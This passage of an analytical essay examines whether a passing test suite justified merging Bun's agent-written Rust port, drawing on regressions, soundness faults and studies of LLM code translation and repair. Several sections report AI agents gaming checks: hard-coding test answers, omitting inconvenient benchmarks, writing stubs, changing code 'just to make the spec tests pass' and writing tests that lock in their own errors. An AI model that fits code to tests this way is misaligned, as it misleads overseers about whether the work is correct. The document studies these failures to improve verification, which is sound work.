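Sumner's list consists of old bugs. He used the suite as evidence against regressions, and it can be good evidence against those even though it missed some old bugs. A Hacker News commenter made much the same point in May, weeks before Kelley wrote. The commenter argued that if the port is an exact copy, "these bugs already exist in the Zig code", and a faithful translation is the first step towards fixing them.

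The reply also explains why Sumner could call the Zig version buggy and still trust its tests. Most of the bugs he listed were memory errors, which he wanted Rust's compiler to prevent. He relied on the suite to show that everything else still worked. The compiler's protection did not depend on the tests, but it was incomplete because by July about 4 per cent of the Rust code was inside unsafe blocks.

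This answers the charge of inconsistency but does not show that the suite is good at finding regressions. The commenter's argument assumes that the port is an exact copy, which the suite has to help establish. Old bugs survive in behavior the tests do not check, and a translation mistake there would survive too. Sumner's list therefore also shows some of what the suite misses.

The list does not show how large those blind spots are, because it leaves out the bugs that tests caught before a release. If programmers make 5,000 mistakes over five years and the suite catches 98 per cent of them, the other 100 reach users, who may well conclude from the long bug list that the tests are poor. If a port then introduces another 5,000 mistakes and agents fix everything the suite catches, about 100 remain and reach users all at once. If the port introduces only 500, about 10 remain. These figures are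 invented, and the suite might catch translation mistakes at a different rate, but they show why passing the same suite justifies more confidence when the port was done carefully.

One of Bun's 19 regressions combined an old fault with a new one. Bun keeps a list of long file names and stores the overflow in blocks. The Zig code sized each block at 2,048 entries, but the port left a placeholder of 64, which cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272. The Zig code also had an off-by-one error at the end of the list, which the agents had copied. Some real projects reached the lower limit and triggered that error, crashing Bun. The suite had passed, so presumably no test loaded that many names.

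The off-by-one error already existed in the Zig code, as the Hacker News commenter would have predicted, but the crash was new. An old bug that caused no trouble can become a regression when something around it changes. Rust's bounds check at least stopped the program. The Zig version for macOS and Linux, which the team compiled without such checks, would have written past the end of the list.

So Kelley's dilemma refutes the claim that a passing suite shows the program works, but not Sumner's narrower claim. Given the suite's blind spots, that claim depends less on the number of assertions than on how few mistakes the agents made and how many the reviewers caught.

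Kelley also disputes how thoroughly the team had checked the old code. Sumner says Bun's runtime functions were continuously fuzzed, while Kelley says the Bun team told Zig's developers on calls that it was not fuzzing anything. Kelley does not date the calls, so the two accounts may describe different periods. If the team began fuzzing late, some of the old bugs may be due to too little checking rather than to the limits of automated checks in general.

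### The case for machine checking

Several researchers and engineers accept that old tests are too weak but do not want to go back to reading all the code. They include John Regehr, a computer scientist who has spent much of his career building tools that find compiler bugs, and Dan Luu, who worked for a decade at Centaur, a small processor maker. Two others, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann and Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, favour mathematical proof. Their shared argument has five premises.

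1. Individual test cases are weak, "even when there are a lot of them". Regehr (2026), in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, points to a C compiler that Anthropic's agents built. It passed the demanding "torture" suite of GCC, an established C compiler, and still had 34 bugs that made it produce wrong programs.
2. Human readers miss too much. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that got through two years of code review.
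3. Agents do badly at whatever nobody checks. Regehr concludes that "we need to take away the freedom to do the job badly".
4. Machines can check far more than people can write down. A generator can produce new inputs indefinitely, and a proof covers every input that its statement mentions.
5. AI makes these checks affordable. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, recalls that proving 8,700 lines of the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years. Language models can now write such proofs, and a small checking program rejects any that are invalid, so a model's wrong guesses do little harm.

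Kleppmann concludes from this that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He would even prefer AI code with such a proof to code written by hand.

The most striking support for doing without human code review comes from Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Centaur did not review code by default and wrote almost no tests by hand. About 1,000 machines generated and ran tests all day for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Luu reports that the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, and that this process produced much higher quality than any review-based process he has seen.

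This is one engineer's recollection of a chip company he left in 2013. Centaur had as many test engineers as designers, which is rare on software teams. It also had an unusually good oracle, because it made processors compatible with Intel's and could compare their results with those of existing chips. Luu has heard many reasons why the method would not suit software, but reports that it worked every time he tried it. The method looks promising for a rewrite, because the old program can serve as the oracle.

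In this camp, Luu relies on randomised tests, while de Moura argues that an agent can fit its code to any fixed testing strategy and that only a proof rules this out. His main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. With little human help, Claude rewrote it in Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing any input under a gigabyte returns the original.

Even with this theorem, someone replacing the old library can't be sure that the new one behaves the same way. A library could recover its own data perfectly and still reject, say, slightly damaged files that the old one accepted. De Moura writes that the new version passed zlib's existing tests, "confirming behavioral equivalence", but his own argument against relying on tests shows why passing them can't confirm it.

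Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move from writing the proof to writing the specification, because a proof is only as useful as the property someone chose to prove. Engineers who prove that a rewrite matches the old program also preserve the old program's mistakes. They could instead prove that the rewrite meets a cleaner specification, but they may then break unpromised behaviour that users rely on, which is Ayende's point.

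The other advocates of machine checking acknowledge limits too. Regehr knows of no good automatic check for architecture or maintainability, and in March he advised against using agents' code where those qualities matter. Agents also need expert direction. In *agentic testing*, Luu, using a model from earlier in 2026, found that agents told to use a technique such as fuzzing or proof mostly applied it superficially.

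Supporters of the Bun merge agree with much of this. Willison (2025), in *Prediction*, a short comment on Kleppmann's post of the same name, wrote that code from language models can benefit enormously from stronger verification. Willison also quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who was impressed by the finished port and denied that having the old program to compare against made it trivial. Dix saw the port as a wider lesson in what AI can do once people build a verification system and direct the AI properly.

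These two camps still disagree mainly about whether to merge before or after further checking. Sumner merged first and began fuzzing Bun's parsers afterwards. Regehr would make fuzzing part of the agents' feedback loop while they are still writing the code, and he believes that the C compiler would not have had its 34 bugs if Anthropic had done so. Checking first delays the merge, but it finds faults before other work builds on them. Merging first lets the team work on one version instead of two, though reverting the merge gets harder every week.

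### Four questions on which the views part

**How much faulty behaviour escapes a passing suite?** If very little does, Sumner was right to merge and let preview users find the rest. His count of 19 regressions suggests that little escapes, but it includes only faults that somebody noticed. PentesterLab expects the worst faults to involve malformed or hostile inputs. Ordinary users rarely send such inputs, and an attacker who finds one of these faults has no reason to report it.

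The case for merging assumes that the tests are an independent check, but they may not be when agents write code to pass them. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, but agents could still have fitted the code to them. Regehr has seen agents hard-code the answers to particular tests and leave out inconvenient benchmarks. A suite that an agent has run thousands of times while repairing its code may be weaker evidence than one it has never seen.

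**Does structure matter if outputs don't reveal it?** Sumner treated passing the suite and being maintainable as separate aims. In a 5 May comment quoted in *Opinion on Bun's RIIR*, he wondered how hard it would be to get a Rust version to pass the suite "and be maintainable". Jenn Cooper, the chief technology officer of Forestwalk, makes the same distinction in a passage quoted by Pike (2026) in *Link*: "Tests verify that code does what it did before." She treats whether the code did it in the right way as a separate question. Lawson finds that agents tend to add one complication per bug and rarely see the simplification that would make them all unnecessary. This matters more for what agents do to the code after the port than for the port itself, which kept Bun's old structure.

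**Can other checks replace reading?** Ayende thinks human review remains crucial, while Luu is comfortable shipping code that no person has reviewed. They are partly talking about different benefits of reading code, which finds faults and also leaves someone who knows how the program works. Luu's experience at Centaur is evidence that heavy testing can replace reading as a way to find faults. It is much weaker evidence that testing can help Liu's engineer, who has to repair an unfamiliar system in the middle of the night. It will take years of maintenance to learn whether that engineer needs a colleague who once read the code or only an agent that can read it on demand.

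## How faulty behaviour gets past a passing suite

On Linux, Bun's test suite made 1,386,826 comparisons on the Rust port, and all of them gave the expected result. A statistical rule converts an unbroken run of successes into an upper limit on the failure rate, which for Bun would be about two failures in a million. But the rule depends on three conditions, and Bun's tests meet none of them.

### Why the assertions do not give a failure rate

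Suppose a program fails on an unknown share p of the inputs that users give it. Somebody draws n inputs from real use, each at random and independently of the others, and the program gets all of them right. The chance of this is

(1 − p)^n.

The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes. To find the highest rate that still fits the result reasonably well, set this chance to 5 per cent and take logarithms of both sides:

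n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A program with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 per cent of such trials, so statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 1,386,826 successes, the limit is about 2.2 in a million. At that rate, a server handling 1,000 requests a second could fail almost eight times an hour.

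Bun's results don't support even this limit, because the assertions are not independent. A test may compare twenty fields of one result or repeat nearly the same comparison in a loop, and once the first comparison passes, the others almost certainly will too. Counting Bun's 60,624 tests instead of its assertions raises the limit to about 50 in a million, and counting its 4,174 test files raises it to about 720 in a million. The rule doesn't specify which count to use, and the highest of these limits is more than 300 times the lowest.

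Nor did anyone draw the inputs from real use. Let w be the share of real use that consists of inputs unlike anything in the suite. The overall failure rate is then

p = (1 − w) × p_tested + w × p_untested.

More passing tests lower only the estimate of p_tested. If w is 1 per cent and the program fails on all of those inputs, then p is at least 1 per cent, however large n is. Choosing test inputs deliberately often helps, because developers include awkward cases that a random sample would rarely contain. But Bun's developers chose many of their inputs after finding faults in the Zig code, and a translation can introduce faults in different places.

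The rule also assumes that the program was finished before anyone drew the test inputs. Almost a quarter of Bun's test files failed at first, and agents changed the port until all of them passed. The final pass is still some evidence that the port works, because a genuine repair also helps with similar inputs outside the suite. But a program that only stored the expected answer to each test would also pass the whole suite, and it would fail on every other input. Estimating a failure rate would require new inputs that the agents hadn't used to make repairs.

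### Four regressions that the tests missed

Sumner describes four of the port's 19 known regressions in detail. He explains what went wrong but not why the tests missed it, so the reasons given here are inferences from the code.

Bun's development server supports hot reloading, which can replace an edited file in a running web page without reloading the page. For projects that use React, a library for building interfaces, the server must first add a helper file to its graph of files. The code that adds it is inside an assertion in the program itself, which checks that the file got the expected position in the graph. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument, and therefore adds the file, in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, and the compiler removes both the macro and its argument from the optimised release builds that users get. Those builds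 never added the file, so hot reloading failed with an error in some React projects.

The fault didn't exist in debug builds, so tests run on a debug build could not have found it. A test on a release build would have needed a React project with HTML routes, and then an edit that invalidated a file the server had already reloaded. Presumably no test did all of this.

Another regression involved UTF-16 text, which Bun reads as a sequence of two-byte numbers. The Zig code divided the number of bytes by two and rounded down, so it ignored any leftover byte. The Rust library function that replaced it panics if a byte is left over. Calling `Blob.text()` on a truncated UTF-16 file had returned a string in the Zig version but crashed the process in the Rust version. The team fixed this by ignoring the leftover byte again.

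Well-formed UTF-16 always has an even number of bytes, so tests written from real text will never contain an odd number by accident, but an attacker might send one on purpose. If a server read uploads this way, a three-byte file (two bytes to mark it as UTF-16 and one more) could have stopped it. Soon after the merge, the team fixed 36 security findings in the new code. *How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (GitHub user michaellady, 2026) classes 13 of them as crashes on untrusted input, although the count doesn't separate faults introduced by the port from those inherited from Zig.

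The crash on projects with very many long file names came from a placeholder. Sumner's figures fit a main list of 8,192 names followed by 4,095 usable overflow blocks. With the Zig block size of 2,048, the capacity is

8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752,

which is Sumner's 8.4 million. With the port's 64, it is

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272.

A comment in the code described the 64 as a stand-in until a later phase of the port, but nobody had replaced it when that phase ended. The porting guide required agents to mark anything they could not translate confidently, and michaellady counted 3,376 such markers in the merged code. Most were probably harmless, but a passing suite doesn't help anyone find the others.

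A project with 200,000 long file names runs the same lines as one with 20 million and gets correct results, so a suite could cover every line and still miss the lower limit. Only a test that loaded more than 270,272 names could have found it, and test projects are usually kept small so that they run quickly.

The last of the four affected Bun's printed messages, which contain markers such as `<r>` that Bun converts into terminal colour codes. The Zig version converted the markers during compilation, before inserting any values. An ordinary Rust function receives its text only when the program runs, so the port inserted the values first and then converted every marker in the finished message, including any in the values.

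The command `bun update -i` prints package names as clickable links. The code that ends a link finishes with a backslash, and the marker `<r>` comes next. The converter treated the backslash as part of the markup, dropped it and printed the r as ordinary text, so the package oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr". The team fixed this with a Rust macro that moved the conversion of markers back to compile time.

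The order of the two steps matters only when an inserted value contains a marker or a backslash, and few values do. Tests also tend to capture a command's output instead of showing it in a terminal, and many command-line tools then omit colours and links. If this command had any tests, the output they checked may never have included a link.

In all four cases, the faulty code agrees with the original on almost every input, so another thousand ordinary tests would probably have passed. Three of the faults come from differences between the two languages, and someone who knew both could have listed those differences and written one test for each fault. A search for unfinished work could have found the fourth fault, the placeholder.

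### Faults with no wrong output to find

Some faults leave every tested result correct. One kind undermines the guarantee that led Sumner to choose Rust. Rust functions are either safe or unsafe, and ordinary code may call safe ones freely. The author of a safe function promises that no such call can cause undefined behaviour, a property called soundness. The compiler cannot check soundness when the function contains an unsafe block.

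By 16 May, two days after the merge, somebody had reported that one of the port's safe functions was unsound. `PathString::init` stores the address and length of a file path but discards the lifetime that would let the compiler check later uses of the memory. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes a short program that demonstrates the fault:

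1. It puts some bytes in memory and creates a `PathString` from them.
2. It frees the memory.
3. It calls `slice()`, another safe function, which returns a reference to the freed memory.

This is a use-after-free, a kind of bug that Rust was supposed to turn into a compiler error, but the compiler accepted it. Miri, an interpreter that checks running Rust code for undefined behaviour, rejected it. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (Abhay's KB, 2026) notes that a proposed fix marked the function as unsafe, which makes callers responsible for the memory but doesn't change how the function works.

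The example proved that safe code could misuse the function, but not that any code in Bun did. If none did, there was no wrong output for a test to find. But the next programmer or agent to call the function could misuse it without any warning. Memory faults can also start outside the 4 per cent of Bun's code that is in unsafe blocks, because a mistake in one such block can let a caller anywhere in the other 96 per cent cause a fault.

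There were other functions like this. Bun's type for web headers allowed a use-after-free in two lines of safe code. Sumner later added the missing lifetime, so the compiler now rejects those lines. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI agents produced a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It proposed eight steps for reducing them, starting with fixing the safe functions that were "wrong today".

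Running the test suite under Miri would find some of these faults, but only on the code paths the tests execute. According to its documentation, Miri cannot establish soundness. It reports undefined behaviour for one way of using the code in one particular execution, so a clean run may mean only that no test used an input that triggers the fault.

The other kind of hidden fault comes from the compiler's optimisations. When a Rust function receives an object through a mutable reference, written `&mut`, the compiler relies on a guarantee that nothing else will access the object while the function uses it. The compiler can then read a field once, keep the value in a processor register and skip later reads from memory. Many of the port's functions broke this guarantee by running some of the user's JavaScript partway through, which could call back into Bun and change the same object. Ordinary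 Zig pointers carry no such guarantee, so the same steps had been allowed in Zig.

For example, Bun counts how many parts of the program are using an object and frees it when the count reaches zero. Suppose the count is 1. A function raises it to 2, runs some JavaScript and then lowers the count again. If the JavaScript also starts using the object, the count in memory rises to 3, and lowering it should leave 2. But the compiled code still has the original 1 in a register and writes that back. The count is then one too low, so Bun may free the object while it is still in use. The program would still behave correctly whenever the JavaScript didn't change the count, as was probably the case in most tests.

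During the port, agents searched for this pattern and wrote a report. The team deleted the report just before the merge, and michaellady recovered it from the history of the port's branch. The agents had narrowed the search in stages:

| Stage | Places in the code |
|---|---|
| Matched the suspicious pattern | 277 |
| Survived a vote by two adversarial reviewers | 73 |
| Machine code reused an outdated value | 23 |
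| Machine code happened to read the value again | 46 |
| Windows-only code that nobody could inspect | 4 |

The report calls the 23 proven because the agents had read the machine code of a release build. The Rust source had broken rules that the compiler had followed correctly. As a result, one loop that was supposed to wait until a condition became true checked it once and then ran forever. In another case, a function could silently drop tasks that the user's JavaScript had scheduled from inside other tasks.

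The 46 places where the code read the value again were still undefined behaviour. The report warns that a small change in the compiler's decisions could make them fail too.

Michaellady reports that the team had fixed 22 of the 23 by the time of the merge. The exception was `handle_reading`, a function for encrypted connections, although three neighbouring functions with the same fault had received a workaround. The team had also changed how Bun generates the connections between JavaScript and Rust, so that most functions called from JavaScript no longer make the promise. This is one person's reading of the source, based on a text search for the workarounds, and it cites evidence for only about ten of the 23 places. Without the workaround, `handle_reading` still broke the rule in the source, but nobody has shown that the merged build still used an outdated value.

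The need to read machine code also leads michaellady to infer that the test suite could not have been relied on to catch such faults. That is plausible, but the agents did the search before the suite had passed on all six platforms, so some of the 23 might have shown up later as test failures.

Memory leaks can also leave every output correct. According to michaellady's summary, a second deleted audit listed 26 structural differences between the Zig and Rust versions and rated four of them high-risk. One of the four leaked a little memory each time Bun discarded an HTTP request or response. Because the responses were correct, comparing them would not have revealed the leak, which would have become obvious only after long periods of traffic. Michaellady found fixes for this leak and one other high-risk difference in the merged code, but did not check the remaining two in detail.

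### Eleven C-to-Rust translators, tested again

Bun is a single project, and its team chose which regressions to describe. Broader evidence comes from research systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Each has its own automated check, and its developers report the share of translations that pass as the success rate. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 of these systems. The developers of only one had tested whether their check rejected translations they knew to be wrong. Twenty-five of the systems repair the translated code after running it on test inputs, but the developers of only six of these reported results on inputs not used in the repairs.

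Hassnain retested the translations from the eleven teams that had published both the original C and their Rust in a form that others could run. Scripts generated the inputs, and a test program ran the C and the Rust on each one and compared every output, including return values, printed text, exit codes and any files written. Some earlier checks had compared much less.

A difference counted only if the C code was well defined on that input. The code had to pass checks for memory errors and undefined behaviour under two compilers, and give identical results at three optimisation levels and with `char` treated as both signed and unsigned. Hassnain then traced each difference to its cause in the Rust source and counted each cause as one defect, however many inputs triggered it.

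All eleven teams had published faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations:

- 93 were outright errors, meaning wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs.
- 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs.
- In 12, the Rust differed from the C because it followed a bug fix or a recorded expected output.
- One involved shifting the bits of a negative number.

The systems' own checks accepted 86 of the 126 faulty translations, and 56 of these contained an outright error. For 81 of the 86, the published check never compared the two programs on an input that would expose the defect. The next table shows how this varied. "No record" means the published files don't show whether the check accepted the faulty translations.

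| System | Its own check | Translations tested again | Faulty | Faulty but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Fuzzing and a model checker | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | Fuzzing the C and Rust together | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| ACTOR | A benchmark's hidden tests | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | Example tests, then fuzzing | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| RustMap | Functional tests and a comparison of logs | 94 | 14 | 1 |
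| SACTOR | The C project's end-to-end tests | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| His2Trans | Project tests | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C2SaferRust | The utilities' end-to-end tests | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RustAssure | Symbolic testing, which treats inputs as unknowns | 4 | 1 | No record |
| Syzygy | Equivalence tests against the C | 1 | 1 | No record |
| PtrTrans | Equivalence unit tests | 1 | 1 | No record |

VERT's check could use a model checker, a tool that tries to prove a property for every input within a set range. One of VERT's C functions computes n(2n − 1), but the Rust translation computes n². For n = 3, the C returns 15 and the Rust returns 9. The model checker ran the Rust on the fixed value 12, gave only 0 and 1 to the version that stood in for the C, and never reached the line meant to compare them. Even a working comparison on 0 and 1 would have passed, because the two formulas agree there. None of the model checker's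 90 recorded successes compared any results, all because of this same flaw.

Sometimes a project's original tests would have caught the fault. The C function `buffer_append_n` adds only as many characters of a text as the caller asks for. The translation from His2Trans ignores that number, so a request to add one character of "hello" adds all five. His2Trans had replaced this library's tests with 14 of its own, none of which called the function. The library's original test for the function fails on the translation.

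In other cases the check ran a suitable input but looked at the wrong result. The utility `head` prints the beginning of a file. C2SaferRust's version could lose the end of its output, and on the file used in one of its own tests it lost 4,095 bytes. That test was meant to check the error message, so it sent the output to a device that always behaves like a full disk and did not compare the text with the expected output. One of SACTOR's tests printed a failure, but the test program then reported success to the operating system, and SACTOR checked only that report.

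The same collection contains a faulty version of `tail`, which prints the end of a file. The command `tail -n 3` prints the last three lines, and `tail -c 3` prints the last three bytes. For a file containing the words "one", "two", "three" and "four" on separate lines, the first command should print the last three words, and the second should print only "ur" and the line break after it.

The original program has a global variable, `count_lines`, which records whether to count lines or bytes, and the `-c` option changes it. C2SaferRust's version stores the new setting in a local variable with the same name, so the global variable keeps its original value and the rest of the program goes on counting lines. As a result, `tail -c 3` prints the lines "two", "three" and "four" instead of the last three bytes.

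A test that used `-n` could not reveal this fault, because counting lines is correct with that option. C2SaferRust's log records the translation as passing the system's tests, but when Hassnain reran them on the published code, one failed because of this defect. A recorded pass is therefore weak evidence unless someone can show that it came from the released code. Similarly, FLOURINE's fuzzer correctly rejected all six of the faulty files, but the team published them as successes.

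About half of ACTOR's 57 defects came from converting text to numbers. C's standard functions read " 12", with a leading space, as 12, and "3.14" as 3 with text left over. Rust's usual function rejects both. As with Bun's odd byte, a programmer can replace one library function with another that has the same purpose and treats nearly all inputs the same way.

Hassnain also applied mutation testing to the new tests, planting bugs in translations that had agreed with the C code. The tests caught 91 per cent of the bugs for PtrTrans but only 20 per cent for C2SaferRust's utilities, even though the scripts had run 8,574 cases on those utilities, compared with 47 inputs in the system's own check. Much of the utilities' code never ran. The 160 defects are therefore a minimum. Dividing by the detection rate wouldn't give a reliable total, because translation mistakes may be easier or harder to catch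 than planted bugs such as a swapped plus sign.

The defect counts also involve some judgement. An AI assistant grouped the differences into defects, and an author independently labelled a sample of 12 cases. They agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed on two decisions about what to count. For one of these two decisions, Hassnain reran the test and restored a defect that the rules had wrongly excluded.

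These results are weak evidence of how many mistakes a current model makes. Several of the systems date from 2024, and RustAssure used GPT-4o, which was released that year. Most of the translations were also far smaller than Bun, and most of the checks were much weaker than Bun's test suite. The finding about checks applies more widely, because a test misses a mistake if none of its inputs expose it, whichever model made the mistake. Checks that compared everything on the right inputs worked. For example, ACTOR's recorded tests exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected.

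### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Agents keep changing the code after a port, and a passing suite is weaker evidence that a bug fix is correct than that a translation is faithful. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Ministral3 (14 billion parameters) and Qwen3-Coder (30 billion) on 212 past changes from eight C projects, including the video library FFmpeg. Of these changes, 187 were bug fixes and 25 were small new features. Each model was given the old file and the developer's description of the change, and was asked once for a new version of the function.

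GPT-4o's patches passed in 124 of the 143 cases (87 per cent) where the researchers could run a test suite. Two doctoral students then inspected all 212 patches and judged only 69 (33 per cent) correct. The 212 include patches that did not compile and patches from a project without tests, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But only 60 of the correct patches came from projects with a test suite, so at least 64 of the 124 passing patches must have been wrong.

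All 56 of GPT-4o's FFmpeg patches that the researchers could test passed, but the students judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct. Chong and colleagues found that developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The old suite then has no test that fails because of the bug, so even a patch that changes nothing passes. For eight of the FFmpeg changes, GPT-4o returned the original code unchanged.

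A mechanical port aims to preserve the old behaviour, so this failure matters less there than in the bug fixes that came after the port. The study's models are old or small and had one attempt each, so a current agent would do far better. But each new fix would still need a test before the suite could show whether the fix worked.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied a task closer to a rewrite, in which a program must keep doing the same job after the software beneath it changes. They built 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database SQLite. For example, newer versions of Python add up a list of decimal numbers slightly more accurately, so the result may no longer match the totals in a company's stored accounts. Nothing crashes, and a quick test with simple numbers shows no difference.

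For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues wrote a fixed set of code fragments for each task, so they could run every possible repair and compare it with a standard that no model saw. A release check that used only typical inputs let through 41 per cent of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, written with access to the release note, reduced this to 6.5 per cent. Both versions of the check blocked 1 per cent of the correct repairs. On 15 groups of tasks that the researchers built after they first saw the effect, the added input reduced the share of wrong repairs let through from 47 to 6 per cent.

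GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, could also write the extra inputs from the release note and the visible requirements, without access to the program. With up to three of its inputs for each task, 7 per cent of the wrong repairs still passed the check. The researchers then added wrong programs chosen because they matched the old output on typical inputs. About 17 per cent of these passed the check with the single unusual input.

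Four models also chose repairs from the menu. The share of attempts in which a wrong repair got through fell as follows:

| Model | Typical inputs only | With one unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 12.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 4.8% | 1.5% |

The drop for GPT-5.6-luna was not statistically significant, because the model made few mistakes to begin with. Tests that the models wrote themselves reduced the number of wrong repairs by less, and none of those reductions was statistically significant.

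These language changes were simple, so the results may not carry over to a whole runtime, and the researchers wrote both the tasks and the menus. Still, one input aimed at a documented change revealed more than the typical inputs had. For a port between languages, the nearest equivalent to a release note is a list of differences between the languages. Such a list is always incomplete, but the behaviour of assertions in release builds would be an obvious entry for Zig and Rust.

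The researchers also let three models write whole programs instead of choosing fragments. Among wrong programs that ran without an error, the unusual input cut the share that passed from 52 to 11 per cent for gpt-oss-20b and from 65 to 11 per cent for qwen3.6. The share fell only from 71 to 48 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna, but this result is uncertain because the model wrote few wrong programs. If the pattern holds, better models will leave fewer faults in a rewrite, but tests will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

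## Whether a suite stays independent when agents write code to pass it

A test provides the strongest evidence when nobody used it while writing the code. Bun's agents used the tests to repair the port until every test passed. Each round of repair probably improved the port, but it also made the final pass less informative, because an agent can make a failing test pass without fixing the underlying bug.

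Suppose a port of the calendar function returns 28 days for February 2000, which had 29 because 2000 is divisible by 400. A test fails, and an agent can make it pass in at least three ways:

- Add the missing rule about years divisible by 400.
- Drop the exception for century years, so that every year divisible by four is a leap year.
- Return 29 whenever the year is 2000.

Only the first repair is right. The second gives wrong answers for 1900 and 2100, and the third for 1600 and 2400, but all three pass the test. Programmers call this overfitting, meaning that the code fits the tested cases but fails on others of the same kind.

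Held-out tests, which nobody uses while writing or choosing the code, can expose overfitting. A held-out test for February 1900 would catch the second repair, and one for February 2400 would catch the third. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a test as held out only if its results, as well as its text, stay hidden until the choice of code is final. An agent that can't read a test but learns whether it passed can keep revising the code until it does.

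Repeated attempts matter because some wrong repairs pass by luck. If one wrong repair in ten passes, an agent that doesn't understand the fault has a 10 per cent chance of passing on its first attempt. With k independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9^k,

which is 88 per cent for 20 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a good agent learns from each failure, so the loss is usually smaller. Still, the most informative result in a port is the first run of each test, before any repair. The first run on Bun's build servers was not quite that, because agents had already been repairing test failures on the development machine.

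### Stubs and changed tests at Bun

Before Bun's agents could run any tests, some wrote code just to get past the compiler. They used stubs, which have the right name and arguments but don't do the work. The agents stopped doing this within hours of Sumner's rule against workarounds that needed long justifications.

A stub whose body is Rust's `todo!` macro stops the program when called, so any test that reaches it fails. A stub that returns zero or an empty list can pass an undemanding test and stay in the code. michaellady (2026) found in *Lessons learned* that none of the `todo!` calls that agents had used to mark blocked work remained at the merge. One workflow also rejected any change that switched off a module another agent had already got working. These checks catch stubs that agents have labelled, but they would not catch an unlabelled substitute, such as the placeholder that later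 crashed Bun on projects with many long file names.

Sumner's claim that nobody skipped or deleted any tests rules out two ways of weakening a suite, but not a third, which is to change what a test expects. Michaellady lists three commits that changed tests in the last 48 hours before the merge:

- One reversed earlier edits that had done more than add tests.
- One switched on some tests that had been off.
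- One recalibrated the tests of very deep nesting in TOML and JSONC, two formats for settings files.

The original TOML test gave Bun 25,000 nested tables and expected an error. Bun's parser calls itself once for each level of nesting, and each call takes up memory, called a frame, on the program's stack, which has a limited size. The test was meant to check that Bun reports an error when the stack runs out, instead of crashing.

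Rust's compiler lets a function reuse stack space it no longer needs, so the stack frames shrank and all 25,000 levels of nesting fit. The test failed because it expected an error and the new parser returned a correct result. The test needed deeper nesting to exhaust the stack again. This innocent explanation is convincing. The port does behave differently from the old program on that input, but hardly anyone can depend on an error at 25,000 levels.

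Michaellady reads the three commits as signs that the suite was "a moving target", which the team calibrated to the new program instead of holding the program to the old tests. Only the recalibration fits that reading, because the other two commits made the suite stricter. The failure message that Sumner prints for the TOML test includes the identifier of the commit that reversed the earlier edits. So it is likely that somebody restored the original tests, the restored TOML test failed, and the team then adjusted it for a known reason, as a careful team would. But the reversal also means that somebody had altered existing tests during the port, so agents or people could edit the suite while using it as the standard.

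Bun's suite also depends on the port because the tests run under `bun test`, Bun's own test runner, which agents had to translate before they could use it. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment on repairing PHP in which the patched interpreter likewise helped to judge its own tests. If the port had made Bun's comparison code too lenient, wrong results could have passed. Nobody has reported such a fault. Sumner's check that the tests were running would not have found one, but somebody could easily have looked for one by putting a few wrong expected values into the tests and confirming that they failed.

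### Tests that agents write from their own code

Bun's team had an advantage because its tests existed before the port. When agents write both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

A developer and several agents replaced the scripting engines of Apache SkyWalking, a system for monitoring software in production, changing about 77,000 lines in five weeks. According to Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project*, Claude sometimes changed code "in unreasonable ways just to make the spec tests pass". The code produced the right outputs, but it used a hack for the particular test instead of a general mechanism. Claude also wrote tests whose expected values matched its own wrong results. The developer used OpenAI's Codex to review the tests, and it caught some of these.

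The developer's main defence was to run more than 1,290 expressions through both the old and new engines and require the same results. Claude could not adjust the expected results to suit its code, because the old engine produced them.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often generated tests lock in a fault. They took 145 past changes from three Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis. The experiment had four steps:

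1. Plant small faults in the code around each change.
2. Keep only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect.
3. Give the faulty code to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and have it write a test of the changed lines, with up to six turns to make the test pass.
4. Run the finished test on both the faulty code and the original.

| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
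|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code, so it locks the fault in | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails only on the faulty code, so it reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

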